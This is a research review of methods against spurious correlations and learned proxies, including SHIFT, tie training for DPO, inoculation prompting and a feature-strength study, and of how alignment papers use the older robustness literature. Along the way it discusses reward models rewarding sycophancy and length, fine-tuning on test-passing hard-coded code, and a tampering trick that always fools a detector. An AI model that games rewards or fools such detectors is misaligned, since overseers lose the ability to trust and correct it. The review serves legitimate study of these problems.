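| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Retraining on the biased data is safe at this stage because the features that encode gender have been removed, so the classifier has to fit the labels with the remaining features. Human judgement also worked better than choosing features automatically, even though the automatic method had the unfair advantage of using the balanced test data. When Marks and colleagues used that data to find and remove the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, worst-group accuracy was 62.9%. Removing neurons in the same way gave only 41.5%.

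### Is SHIFT better than deleting words?

A 2025 critique, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, shows that a much simpler method does as well on this task. The method deletes pronouns and titles such as "she" and "Mr" from the biographies, then trains a linear probe on an early layer of the same language model. The probe reached 89.2% on the worst group, without any autoencoder. SHIFT itself was doing something close to deleting words. Only ten of the 55 features it removed came from the point where the model first reads in the words, but removing just those ten gave 72.3%, compared with 58.5% for removing just the other 45.

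Deleting words works only if someone already knows that gender is the proxy, whereas SHIFT could expose a proxy that nobody had noticed. But if SHIFT succeeded here only because the proxy consisted of a few words, it might fail on proxies that can't be deleted. Approval and good behaviour differ much less obviously than "he" and "she". The critique found no research on separating concepts of that kind, such as flattery and correctness.

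Researchers have also debated whether SHIFT avoids using exceptions to the proxy. To interpret the features, Marks and colleagues looked at passages from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. Those passages had no profession labels, but they probably mentioned some female professors, which could help a person tell a gender feature from a profession feature. One of the researchers behind SHIFT replied that the biased biographies alone would probably have been enough for this.

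In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), Yin, Wei and colleagues repeated the test with larger models. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Probe on a few autoencoder features | 70.0% | 87.5% | 91.0% |
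| Concept bottleneck | 67.7% | 86.8% | 91.5% |

On the larger models, SHIFT needed the retraining step. Without it, the Gemma-2-2B classifier no longer depended on gender (its predictions matched the person's gender only 51.6% of the time), but it identified the profession only 72.8% of the time. The original classifier had probably given the profession features too little weight, because gender alone fit the labels.

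The concept bottleneck, a simpler method that classifies a text only by how closely it matches a list of concepts, beat SHIFT with retraining on the largest model. Yin and colleagues' own method, also simpler, replaces SHIFT's search for important features with a sparse linear regression. With retraining, it scored about the same as SHIFT on all three models. On the largest, it took 125 seconds, compared with 1,056 for SHIFT, not counting the time a person spends interpreting the features.

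Better autoencoders might make SHIFT more effective. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) fine-tuned autoencoders on text similar to the biographies to help them learn rarer features, and report a 12.5% increase in worst-group accuracy. But they chose which features to remove by measuring each feature's effect on gender predictions in the balanced, labelled data. Nobody would have such data if the proxy were perfect, so the result does not show that a person could have found the right features.

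Researchers have also turned SHIFT into two benchmarks for comparing autoencoders. Spurious Correlation Removal trains a biased probe and measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the features most associated with the proxy. Targeted Probe Perturbation tests whether removing the features for one class damages only the probe for that class. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) recommends against using either. When each test removed 500 features, both scores fell as the autoencoders received more training, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, worse autoencoders tended to score higher on Spurious Correlation Removal when it removed many features.

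The scores are also noisy. When the first benchmark removed 500 features, repeated runs on the same autoencoder averaged 0.351, but two autoencoders tested once each would have to differ by at least 0.086 for the difference to be reliable. Chanin's results mean that progress on these benchmarks is weak evidence that SHIFT is getting better, though they aren't evidence against using SHIFT to repair a classifier.

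### Predicting which feature a model will learn

If a developer can't remove a perfect proxy, it would still help to know whether a model will learn it. A 2026 study of language models, carried out with an automated research system from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found that this is often predictable. The researchers chose 37 features that a text can have or lack, such as being in Spanish, containing code, sounding confident or telling lies. They then trained classifiers on data where two of these features always appeared together. For example, one class might be Spanish passages with code and the other English passages without it. Testing the classifier on English passages with code and Spanish passages without it would then show which feature it had learned.

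Of the possible pairs, 663 were usable. The researchers ran each in both directions (the other version of the example would pair English with code), which made 1,326 contests. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and also fitted linear probes to its activations. For each contest they measured how strongly the classifier favoured feature A over feature B on the conflicting passages, as an average of log odds, d(A, B). They then looked for a single number for each feature, its strength s, such that

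$$d(A, B) \approx s_A - s_B$$

As with chess ratings, the difference between two features' strengths gives the odds. If the strengths differ by 3, the classifier should follow the stronger feature with odds of about e³, or 20 to 1. To test the strengths, the researchers fitted them with one pair of features left out at a time, then predicted which feature the classifier would follow for that pair. They were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

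For probes, there is a simple explanation of what makes a feature strong. Let $\delta_A$ be the average change in the model's activations when a text has feature A instead of lacking it, and define $\delta_B$ in the same way. If the effects simply add up, the two training classes differ by $\delta_A + \delta_B$, and a simple probe measures how far a text lies along that direction. A text that has A but not B lies $(\delta_A - \delta_B)/2$ from the midpoint between the classes, so its score is

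$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_A - \delta_B) \cdot (\delta_A + \delta_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\delta_A\rVert^2 - \lVert\delta_B\rVert^2\right)$$

The probe follows whichever feature changes the activations more. If $\delta_A$ has length 3 and $\delta_B$ has length 2, the score is 2.5 in favour of A. The size of this change resembles what Hermann and colleagues called availability. It explains fine-tuning less well, and the strengths for probing and fine-tuning were only weakly correlated.

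The strongest features included the language of the passage and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits. The weakest included lying, harmful advice, flattery and references to being an AI, which are the features a safety monitor would most need to detect. One model learned to separate emotional passages full of lies from truthful passages in a flat tone. When it was then given a flat passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that underground engines cause the tides, it grouped the passage with the truthful ones at odds of about 270 to 1. The safety features were stronger in fine-tuned versions of a 27-billion-parameter model, though only harmfulness was much stronger.

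Naming the intended feature in the prompt during fine-tuning usually moved the model towards that feature, and with the larger model this worked even for lying. Naming it hardly affected the probes. Inoculation prompting, a related technique, names an unwanted behaviour instead. Making the weaker feature more intense, for instance by turning every sentence into a lie, multiplied the odds in its favour by about 40 on average with fine-tuning, but by only about 1.2 with probes.

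Adding exceptions also helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. This supports the earlier explanation of why a small share of exceptions largely fixed CoinRun but not Waterbirds. The researchers also tried adding one of the two missing combinations in full, labelled by the weaker feature. The classifier then handled the other missing combination correctly in 69% of cases. It usually failed when the two features' strengths differed by more than about 12.7, and most of these failures involved safety features such as lying.

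The researchers designed the experiments, but AI systems carried out most of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. AI models also wrote and labelled most of the passages. The researchers only spot-checked these passages and consider them the biggest risk to the results. They think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, but put the chance that the overall story is correct at around 80%.

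## Do these ideas help when language models are trained on preferences or instructions?

To turn a language model into an assistant, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores responses. It then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. For a prompt x with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the reward model's loss is

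$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where r is the score. If the preferred response scores 1.5 points higher, the model gives it an 82% chance of winning the comparison, and the loss is 0.20.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It trains the language model with the same loss, but the score measures how much training has raised a response's probability:

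$$r_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability of giving response y, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that probability before this training, and β is a constant. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the preferred response's probability and halved the other's, the difference in scores is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14.

Both methods teach a model to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, so any feature that tends to differ between the two can become a proxy for quality. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the features that reward models rely on.

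A proxy such as emoji count can do harm even when every label is right. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) used pairs of responses in which one was safe and always labelled as preferred. They inserted emojis, usually more of them in the safe response, and trained a small Llama model on these pairs with DPO. They then tested it on pairs where the safe response usually had fewer emojis. The model was right 59.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though its training had included 500 extra pairs meant to discourage reliance on emojis.

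The way developers collect comparisons can also add proxies. If one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, any consistent difference between their responses will predict the label. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that spurious features are more likely when the data come from a few pairs of models than from a large and varied pool, and finds that the resulting biases are especially strong on some tasks.

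### Does more data remove the proxy?

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed what DPO would learn from unlimited data. Their proof covers any number of features, but the case of one core feature and one proxy shows how it works. Let c be the preferred response's value on the core feature minus the rejected response's value, and let s be the same difference for the proxy. The weight that training adds to the proxy is then proportional to

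$$\mathbb{E}[c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s] - \mathbb{E}[cs]\,\mathbb{E}[c]$$

where 𝔼 is an average over the training distribution. More data from the same distribution gives better estimates of these averages but doesn't change them, so if the expression isn't zero, the model will keep relying on the proxy however much data it gets. Moya and colleagues proved that the weight is "generically" nonzero if the proxy differs on average between preferred and rejected responses, or if it is correlated with the core feature.

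The proof assumes that the model scores a response by a weighted sum of fixed features and that training changes only the weights. It assumes that differences in score stay well below 1, so the loss's gradient is approximately linear. It further assumes that people's preferences depend only on the core features and that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. Moya and colleagues also show that the same analysis applies to training a linear reward model for RLHF.

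"Generically" allows an important exception. Suppose longer responses tend to be better, and the difference in length, s, is a multiple of the difference in quality, c, plus unrelated noise: s = ρc + noise. Then 𝔼[s] = ρ𝔼[c] and 𝔼[cs] = ρ𝔼[c²], so the two terms cancel and length gets no weight, although it is correlated with quality. This is a familiar result in statistics. If people's choices follow the logistic model exactly and the model includes every core feature, fitting the model to unlimited data gives the irrelevant features no weight. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026), an online summary of the research, therefore goes too far in suggesting that these methods make AI systems care about every feature that correlates with true value in training.

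The exception disappears if the model's core feature, like the proxy, is only a noisy measure of true quality. The same equations then split the weight between the two features, with more going to the less noisy one, as Ye and colleagues found for ordinary linear models. This case is probably more realistic, because a model can count words exactly but can only estimate whether an argument is sound.

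One experiment by Moya and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a small neural network on comparisons whose core features were noisy versions of a hidden quality score, while one spurious feature tracked that score much more closely. When they reversed the spurious correlations, the network chose the better option only about 25% of the time. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not help.

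### Training on ties

One remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in their spurious features to the training data, and picks the "preferred" response in each pair at random. The loss function stays the same.

A random label on two equally good responses penalizes a model for scoring one higher than the other. Suppose a model scores the longer response 2 points higher. Its loss is 0.13 if the label favors the longer response and 2.13 if it favors the shorter one, for an average of 1.13. If the model scored the two equally, its loss would be 0.69 either way. Training therefore pushes the two scores together. Because the responses have the same core features, this can only happen if the model puts less weight on the features that differ.

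Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ the average squared difference in the spurious features in those pairs, and σ² the same average for the ties. If each spurious feature varies equally and independently, and given a further stability condition, tie training multiplies the spurious weights by at most

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda + (1 - \alpha)\sigma^2}$$

If 30% of the pairs are ties and σ² is five times λ, this is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about a third. The weights reach zero only if all the pairs are ties, but such a dataset would not teach the model what people want.

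Moya and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. Each prompt described two hotels and asked which was better for the user. The right answer depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. The descriptions also included irrelevant facts, such as the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, but in the 5,000 training pairs these almost perfectly tracked which hotel was better. The ties were pairs of hotels that were about equally good. In "informative" ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the most impressive irrelevant facts and the other had the least impressive. In uninformative ties, the irrelevant facts tracked the hotels' quality, so they differed little between the two hotels. The table shows the accuracy of each model.

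| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With 30% uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With 30% informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Informative ties raised accuracy by more than 22 points when the correlation was reversed, without reducing accuracy on data like the training data. Uninformative ties achieved more than half of that gain, which Moya and colleagues attribute to a weak regularizing effect of the random labels. So the contrast in irrelevant facts explains only part of the improvement. Oddly, the model trained with informative ties also did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, although any remaining preference for impressive lobbies should have had the opposite effect.

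In a separate set of runs, making 10% of the training pairs ties raised accuracy when the correlation was reversed from 64.1% to 75.5%, and making half of them ties raised it to 86.4%. The experiments used artificial preferences and a model that is very small by current standards, so the results show that the method can work but not how much it would reduce sycophancy or wordiness in a commercial assistant.

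### Which ties to use

The October follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, examined whether fewer ties would be enough if they were well chosen. A tie changes the model's weights in proportion to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the model's scores for the two responses, so a tie has no effect if the scores are already equal. The simplest selection rule is therefore to train a model on the ordinary pairs, find the ties whose scores differ most, and train a new model with those included.

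With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy on the reversed correlation was 92.1% on a version of the hotel task, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. On the emoji task, it was 68.4%, compared with 59.3%. On the hotel task, 300 chosen ties worked better than 750 random ones. A rule that estimates each tie's effect from gradients, which needs more computation, did no better.

Using ties, or pairs of equally good responses, to detect reliance on spurious correlations resembles Just Train Twice, but that method needs a first model that still makes mistakes on its training data. Ties have no right answer to memorize, so a model that strongly prefers one of the two responses is relying on something irrelevant, even if it fits all the ordinary pairs.

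In these experiments the researchers knew the proxy and made ties by editing it. For example, they removed all the emojis from the safe response and paired the edited version with the original. For unknown proxies, a developer could ask a language model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality, and have people or other models check the result. Annotators also sometimes call two responses equally good, and a developer could train on these pairs instead of discarding them. If some of the pairs differ in a proxy that nobody has noticed, tie training should still reduce that proxy's weight. This is the main advantage of ties over collecting examples that contradict a known proxy, as in Waterbirds.

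### Who decides that two responses are equal?

When the researchers presented tie training online, one commenter said it seemed like cheating, because it weakens the correlation by changing the dataset. The commenter asked whether it could help in the case that most worries alignment researchers, where a response earns reward because it looks good to a fallible judge. The researchers replied that it could if someone collected pairs of responses that were equally good but did not look equally good. They conceded that such pairs may be hard to find and that tie training doesn't help find them.

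Another participant described a harder version of the problem. Suppose developers label the training data by a quick judgement that has a correlation of 0.8 with true quality. The model would probably learn whatever makes a response look good at a glance, because that best predicts the labels. Nobody can observe true quality directly, but a slower, more careful judgement might have a correlation of 0.95 with it. Developers could then collect responses that are tied on the careful judgement but differ on the quick one. The researchers agreed that training on these ties would reduce the weight the model gives to features that fool only the quick judgement, but could not make the model better than the careful judgement. The participant thought this might work but wanted to see a real test first.

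Tie training addresses goal misgeneralization, where the labels are right but the model learns the wrong goal from them, but it doesn't correct wrong labels. If polish biases even the careful judge, the judge will rate a polished, slightly wrong response equal to a plain, correct one. Training a model to be indifferent between them teaches it to trade correctness for polish at the same rate as the judge.

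Random labels avoid one source of error. A developer could instead ask the judge which of two nearly equal responses is slightly better, but irrelevant features are most likely to sway a judgement when the difference is small. If the judge tended to pick the longer response, training on its labels would strengthen the model's reliance on length as a proxy for quality.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) takes a different approach to updating what a model knows without changing its style. It treats the facts in a response as the core feature and style as the spurious one. It deliberately adds a style bias that cancels the one in the ordinary pairs, instead of labelling extra pairs at random. This can remove the average difference in style, which random labels leave in place, but it relies on an extra assumption that can fail when different formats have their own styles. It also doesn't remove the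 part of the problem caused by a correlation between facts and style.

### Naming the proxy in the training prompt

If developers know the proxy but can't collect ties or exceptions, they can try inoculation prompting. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, and leave it out when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on restaurant reviews. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to predict each review's sentiment on a scale from 0 to 4, and gave it a list of the topics the review mentioned. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 0, 1 or 2. The test data had the opposite pattern.

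One of the added instructions was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." Without such an instruction, a model trained on the biased data was much less accurate on the test data than one trained on unbiased data. The best of six instructions recovered most of the lost accuracy, and even the worst did much better than ordinary training followed by a warning at test time that any review could have any score. As a control, Wichers and colleagues made the same claim about food or shoe size instead of ambiance. This worked much less well, so the benefit came from naming the right proxy, not just from using different prompts for training and testing.

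Wichers and colleagues suggest that the instruction works because it leaves training with less to teach. Let $T^*$ be the strength of the unwanted behaviour in the training data, and $T_{\text{prompt}}$ its strength when the untrained model receives the instruction. In their simple model, training changes the behaviour under ordinary prompts by

$$k\,(T^* - T_{\text{prompt}})$$

where k measures how well the effect of training carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose the training data rate ambiance reviews 2.5 points higher than others. If the instruction already makes the model rate them 2 points higher, training has to add only 0.5, and only that part can carry over. This predicts that instructions with a stronger effect on the untrained model should protect better. Across the instructions in the review experiment, the correlation between the two was 0.90, though it was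 between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other experiments.

The method of Tsirigotis and colleagues for Waterbirds works on a similar principle, but it supplies the proxy's prediction by adjusting the network's scores during training, whereas inoculation prompting uses a sentence in the prompt. Inoculation prompting doesn't need training examples in which the proxy fails. However, the review data were easier in one respect than a dataset with a perfect proxy, because mentions of ambiance separated high scores from low ones but not a 3 from a 4, so the model could still improve its predictions by using the rest of the review.

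The instruction has to describe the proxy quite precisely. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on conversations in which the user always proposed the correct answer to a maths problem, and the assistant praised the user and confirmed the answer. The model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this, but the instruction was much less effective when "Behave" was replaced with "Respond". Instructions to praise the user reduced how much the model praised users who were wrong, but generally did not stop it from agreeing with them.

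Inoculation can also suppress a trait the developer wants. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on responses that were both empathetic and playful, while instructing it to be playful. The model learned neither trait, probably because playful responses also tend to be empathetic. When the training responses were playful and brief, and the instruction was to be brief, the model learned to be playful without becoming brief. The method is therefore least reliable when the instruction for the proxy also brings out the core feature.

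Inoculation also made two of the six tested models more likely to misbehave when a user explicitly asked them to. Preliminary experiments suggested that its protection may weaken with longer training. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, so they do not show how well the method works in RLHF. Unlike tie training, inoculation can't address a proxy that nobody has thought of.

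### Group DRO for preferences

Other researchers have applied group DRO to preference training more directly. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average DPO loss with the loss of the worst-off group:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_g \; L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi; D_g)$$

Here $D_g$ is the set of comparisons from group g. A group is usually a set of people whose preferences may differ from the majority's, such as one demographic, but it can also be a topic. As in group DRO, training multiplies a group's weight by an exponential of its loss. The algorithm draws groups in proportion to their size, then scales up the losses of small groups to compensate, so a loss from a group with 10% of the data is multiplied by ten. On a dataset of opinions from around the world, the method improved results for the worst-performing groups and made losses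 more equal across groups.

This method addresses a different problem from Waterbirds, because groups of people can disagree about which response is better, while each Waterbirds image has one correct label. Ramesh and colleagues therefore include the group in the prompt, unlike in ordinary group DRO, so the model can give different groups different answers. Protecting a minority's preferences doesn't correct for a proxy that is equally misleading in every group, such as response length. To target length with this method, a developer would have to define groups by it, for instance by separating out the pairs where people preferred the shorter response.

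Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, infer the groups during RLHF instead. They add a small classifier to the critic, the network that predicts how much reward a response will earn. The classifier learns to divide the data into two groups whose average rewards, $R_1$ and $R_2$, differ as much as possible. The language model then learns to maximize

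$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, R_2)$$

where β sets the size of the penalty for unequal groups. The method also lets the model move further from its starting point on harder data. Zheng and colleagues report more stable training and better results than standard RLHF, both for a general assistant and for summarizing text.

Splitting the data to expose the largest difference is similar to what EIIL does for classifiers. Unlike group DRO, a variance penalty can favor lowering one group's reward even when no other group benefits. Suppose β is 1 and two equally large groups have average rewards of 6 and 2. The objective is 4 − 4 = 0. Lowering the first group's reward to 3 would raise the objective to 2.5 − 0.25 = 2.25. The group DRO objective would stay at 2, the worst group's reward.

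The rewards in this method also come from a reward model. If that model has learned to favour long responses, a policy can get equal rewards in both groups by writing equally long responses in each. The method can make a language model's rewards more even across groups, but it can't correct a proxy the reward model has already learned.

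## Which findings have alignment researchers left unused?

Research on spurious correlations produced training methods and ways to test them, and alignment researchers could borrow either. Six alignment works from 2022 to 2026 deal closely with learned proxies. To show what each took from the earlier research, the table lists which of Sagawa (group DRO), Koh (WILDS) and Kirichenko (last-layer retraining) appear in its references. The table also shows how each work scores the cases where the proxy fails. The last row is the online study that ranked 37 text features by strength, and its entries record what the study's text names.

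| Work | Group DRO | WILDS | Last-layer retraining | Score where the proxy fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited | Failure rate with the coin moved |
| Shah and colleagues | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited | Separate results for each test condition |
| Roger and colleagues | Not cited | Not cited | Cited and adapted | Ranking of real against fake positives |
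| Marks and colleagues | Mentioned only | Not cited | Mentioned only | Worst-group accuracy |
| Wichers and colleagues | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited | Accuracy with the correlation reversed |
| Feature-strength study (2026) | Not named | Not named | Finding mentioned, method not named | Average over two conflicting combinations |

None of the six papers cites WILDS or runs group DRO, and only Roger and colleagues use last-layer retraining. Timing explains why Langosco and colleagues don't use last-layer retraining, which appeared in April 2022, a few months before the conference version of their paper. But group DRO and WILDS were more than a year old by then.

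The six works are a small, non-random sample. They all study proxies, so they are more likely than a typical alignment paper to cite this research. They also share authors. Samuel Marks and Fabien Roger each led one of the papers, and both co-wrote the inoculation prompting paper by Wichers and colleagues. That paper cites none of the three, though both men had cited last-layer retraining before, so a missing citation doesn't prove ignorance of the work. Langosco and colleagues also knew the neighbouring research well enough to cite invariant risk minimization and a related method that their co-author David Krueger had helped develop.

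### Reporting the worst group

Only Marks and colleagues report worst-group accuracy by name. Their results show why the metric matters, since their original classifier was far less accurate on its worst group than on average.

Roger and colleagues get much of the same benefit in another way. They score a detector only on examples where every measurement looks good, so it gets no credit for spotting obvious failures. In three of their four datasets, they also made fake positives much more common in the validation data than in the training data. In the function-correctness data, for example, fake positives make up 40% of the validation programs, compared with 5% of the training programs. The designers of Waterbirds balanced their test set for the same reason, so that it had enough rare cases for a reliable score.

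Their score is still an average over pairs, though. Suppose one trick accounts for a tenth of the fake positives and always fools the detector, while the detector ranks every other fake below every real positive. The detector would get a good score, 0.90, but would never catch an AI system that used only that trick. The vault examples come from hand-written templates, including 76 for the harder actions, so each kind of tampering would be easy to score separately.

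In the restaurant-review experiment by Wichers and colleagues, the reversed test data contain only combinations that were missing from training. Accuracy on these data is therefore an average over the two groups where the proxy fails. Wichers and colleagues give each group's accuracy in an appendix.

The feature-strength study could benefit most from this lesson, because its measure is an average over the two conflicting cases. If a classifier trained on Spanish code and English prose favoured language by 6 on Spanish prose but code by 2 on English code, the average would be (6 − 2)/2 = 2 in favour of language, even though the classifier followed code in one case. The difference between the cases is usually small, with a median of 1.3, so it rarely matters when one feature is much stronger.

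Looking at the worse of the two cases, not just the average, matters more when the features are about equally strong. In about 40% of such fine-tuning runs, the model collapsed and gave nearly every passage the same label. Such a model follows language in one case and code in the other, so its average is close to zero. A model that gave both features equal weight would also average zero, but its result in the worse case would be different.

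### Ordinary training and balanced data

Alignment researchers have applied the second lesson, to compare a new method with simple ones, more often than their citations suggest. Shah and colleagues trained separate agents on 25-step, 100-step and 200-step games, then tested them all in the same 200-step game. WILDS recommends this approach of changing the training data while keeping the test fixed. The agent trained on 100-step games behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step games, so seeing some stretches without monsters was enough to produce nearly the same behavior.

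Wichers and colleagues make the widest range of comparisons. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on Python solutions that passed the one test shown in the prompt by hard-coding its answer. During training, they added one of four instructions to do this, such as a request for code that passes only the given test. They compared the result with the model before fine-tuning, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, training on correct solutions only, and adding a warning at test time. With two of the four instructions, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before fine-tuning, even though every training solution was hard-coded. When half of the training solutions were correct, it did so with all four.

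Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with a classifier trained on balanced data, but not with the simpler method of deleting gendered words, which was later found to work about as well as SHIFT.

Roger and colleagues were surprised that simple baselines beat most of their techniques on the function-correctness data. Knowing the DomainBed results would have made this less surprising, although the models' poor predictions of the measurements may better explain the baselines' success.

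The papers in the set mostly neglect the part of this lesson about tuning the ordinary method. Idrissi and colleagues had shown how much a wider search of settings can improve ordinary training. Langosco and colleagues list one set of training settings for their agents. The failure appeared with all ten random seeds, so it was not a fluke of initialization, but this doesn't show how much it depends on the settings. A search over settings would have needed some levels with the coin moved, because when the coin is always at the end of the level, every setting that gets the agent there looks equally good.

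### Which labels chose the settings?

Methods that train without group labels often use them for tuning, so a paper needs to state which labels it used to choose its settings. Roger and colleagues state clearly that they tuned training to predict the measurements and used the true answers on the untrusted data only to decide which techniques to present in the main text. This still gives the presented techniques a slight advantage, since they were selected partly for doing well. Marks and colleagues also emphasize that SHIFT never uses labelled data beyond the biased training set.

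Inoculation prompting has a less obvious version of the problem. Wichers and colleagues recommend trying candidate instructions on the untrained model and choosing the one that brings out the unwanted behaviour most strongly. For the restaurant reviews, they measured this as

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{same correlation}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{reversed correlation}}$$

If an instruction gives 70% accuracy on reviews with the training data's correlation and 40% on reviews with the opposite correlation, its score is 30 points. This score predicted protection very well, but computing it requires labelled reviews that contradict the proxy. A developer who had those could add them to the training data instead. Measuring how much a mention of ambiance raises the model's predicted rating wouldn't require sentiment labels, but it might not predict protection as well.

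Wichers and colleagues report results for the worst instruction as well as the best, which reduces the risk of overstating how well their method works. They also treat the competing method, a warning at test time, fairly by trying seven warnings in the sycophancy experiment and reporting the best.

### Testing on several datasets

Most of the set follows the fourth lesson. Langosco and colleagues used four tasks with different kinds of proxy. In one, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. In another, the agent collected keys to open chests but earned reward only for the chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

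Roger and colleagues found that the ranking of techniques can change even within one dataset. On the vault examples, two of their probes stayed accurate however common the fake positives were. When fake positives were very common, though, both did worse than a technique that first removes the direction in the activations that predicts the measurements, then fits a probe to what is left. Comparing the techniques at a single rate of fake positives would not have shown this change.

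The feature-strength study repeated part of its work on four other language models. The ranking of features was almost identical on all four for probes (rank correlations of 0.98 or 0.99) and similar for fine-tuning (0.82 to 0.92). Reward-model training and DPO also favoured the same features. The pattern held only partly with six correlated features instead of two, which is a reason for caution because real data contain many.

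SHIFT is the exception. Marks and colleagues tested it on one dataset, with one pair of professions and one proxy, gender. Yin and colleagues later tried larger models on the same task, but changing the model doesn't test whether SHIFT works on a proxy harder to recognize than gender.

### Does the literature need data that alignment researchers lack?

Marks and colleagues give the most direct reason for setting this research aside. They write that nearly all of it relies on labelled data in which the proxy predicts the label less accurately than the intended feature does. This is true of the best-known methods, such as last-layer retraining, which hardly helped on Waterbirds-100%.

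However, the chest X-rays they cite from Zech and colleagues are a weak example of a task where each class comes from a different source. Both of the main hospital systems in that study supplied images with and without pneumonia. About two-thirds of the Mount Sinai images showed no pneumonia, and group DRO or simple balancing could have used them as counterexamples to the rule that a Mount Sinai X-ray means pneumonia.

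Exceptions can also be easy to create when developers control the training environment. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, they found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to seek coins wherever they were. The argument is much stronger when the proxy is an overseer's approval, because nobody may be able to label the exceptions correctly.

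Marks and colleagues also argue that a proxy is a problem because nobody intended the model to use it, not because it predicts too poorly. They are right, but group labels also reflect an intention, since whoever labels the backgrounds in Waterbirds has already decided that the background shouldn't affect the classification. Lin and colleagues' theorem implies that this kind of decision has to come from outside the data, so SHIFT and group DRO differ mainly in when and in what form a person supplies it.

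The lessons about testing still apply when the training data contains no exceptions to the spurious correlation. Marks and colleagues needed a balanced, labelled test set to show that SHIFT worked, and anyone else would need one to show that their own method worked.

Roger and colleagues raise the same objection to reweighting, but they still tested their version of last-layer retraining and published its poor results, which are better evidence than the argument alone.

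### Do agents need different methods?

Langosco and colleagues call existing research on distribution shift "largely complementary" to theirs, because it mostly had not distinguished incompetence from the skilled pursuit of a wrong goal. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't imply that the older methods would fail on agents. Langosco and colleagues suggest that one of them, invariant prediction, might help, but none of the six works tried it.

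Group methods could apply to some examples but not others. Shah and colleagues' shield-hoarding agent saw some moments without monsters in training, and a developer could have given those more weight. The Gopher example contains nothing to reweight, because all ten sample dialogues had exactly two unknown variables.

Another of their examples has even less in common with the Waterbirds literature. An agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. At first it chops so badly that chopping faster is always better. Once it becomes skilled, it clears the forest and earns almost nothing for a long time before it learns to chop less. The agent's own progress causes the shift, so when it fails, the past data contain no examples with both few trees and a skilled agent, and group DRO has no such group to upweight.

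Shah and colleagues also write that greater scale can often improve robustness, which would reduce the need for special methods. Earlier research gives this mixed support. In the 2020 study of model size by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, ordinary training did badly on the worst group at every size. But better pretraining has since helped a great deal on Waterbirds.

### Was the earlier work only about images and capability?

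The feature-strength study gives a different reason. According to the study, most earlier research examined image models and treated the failure as a limit on what a model can do rather than as evidence about how models generalize.

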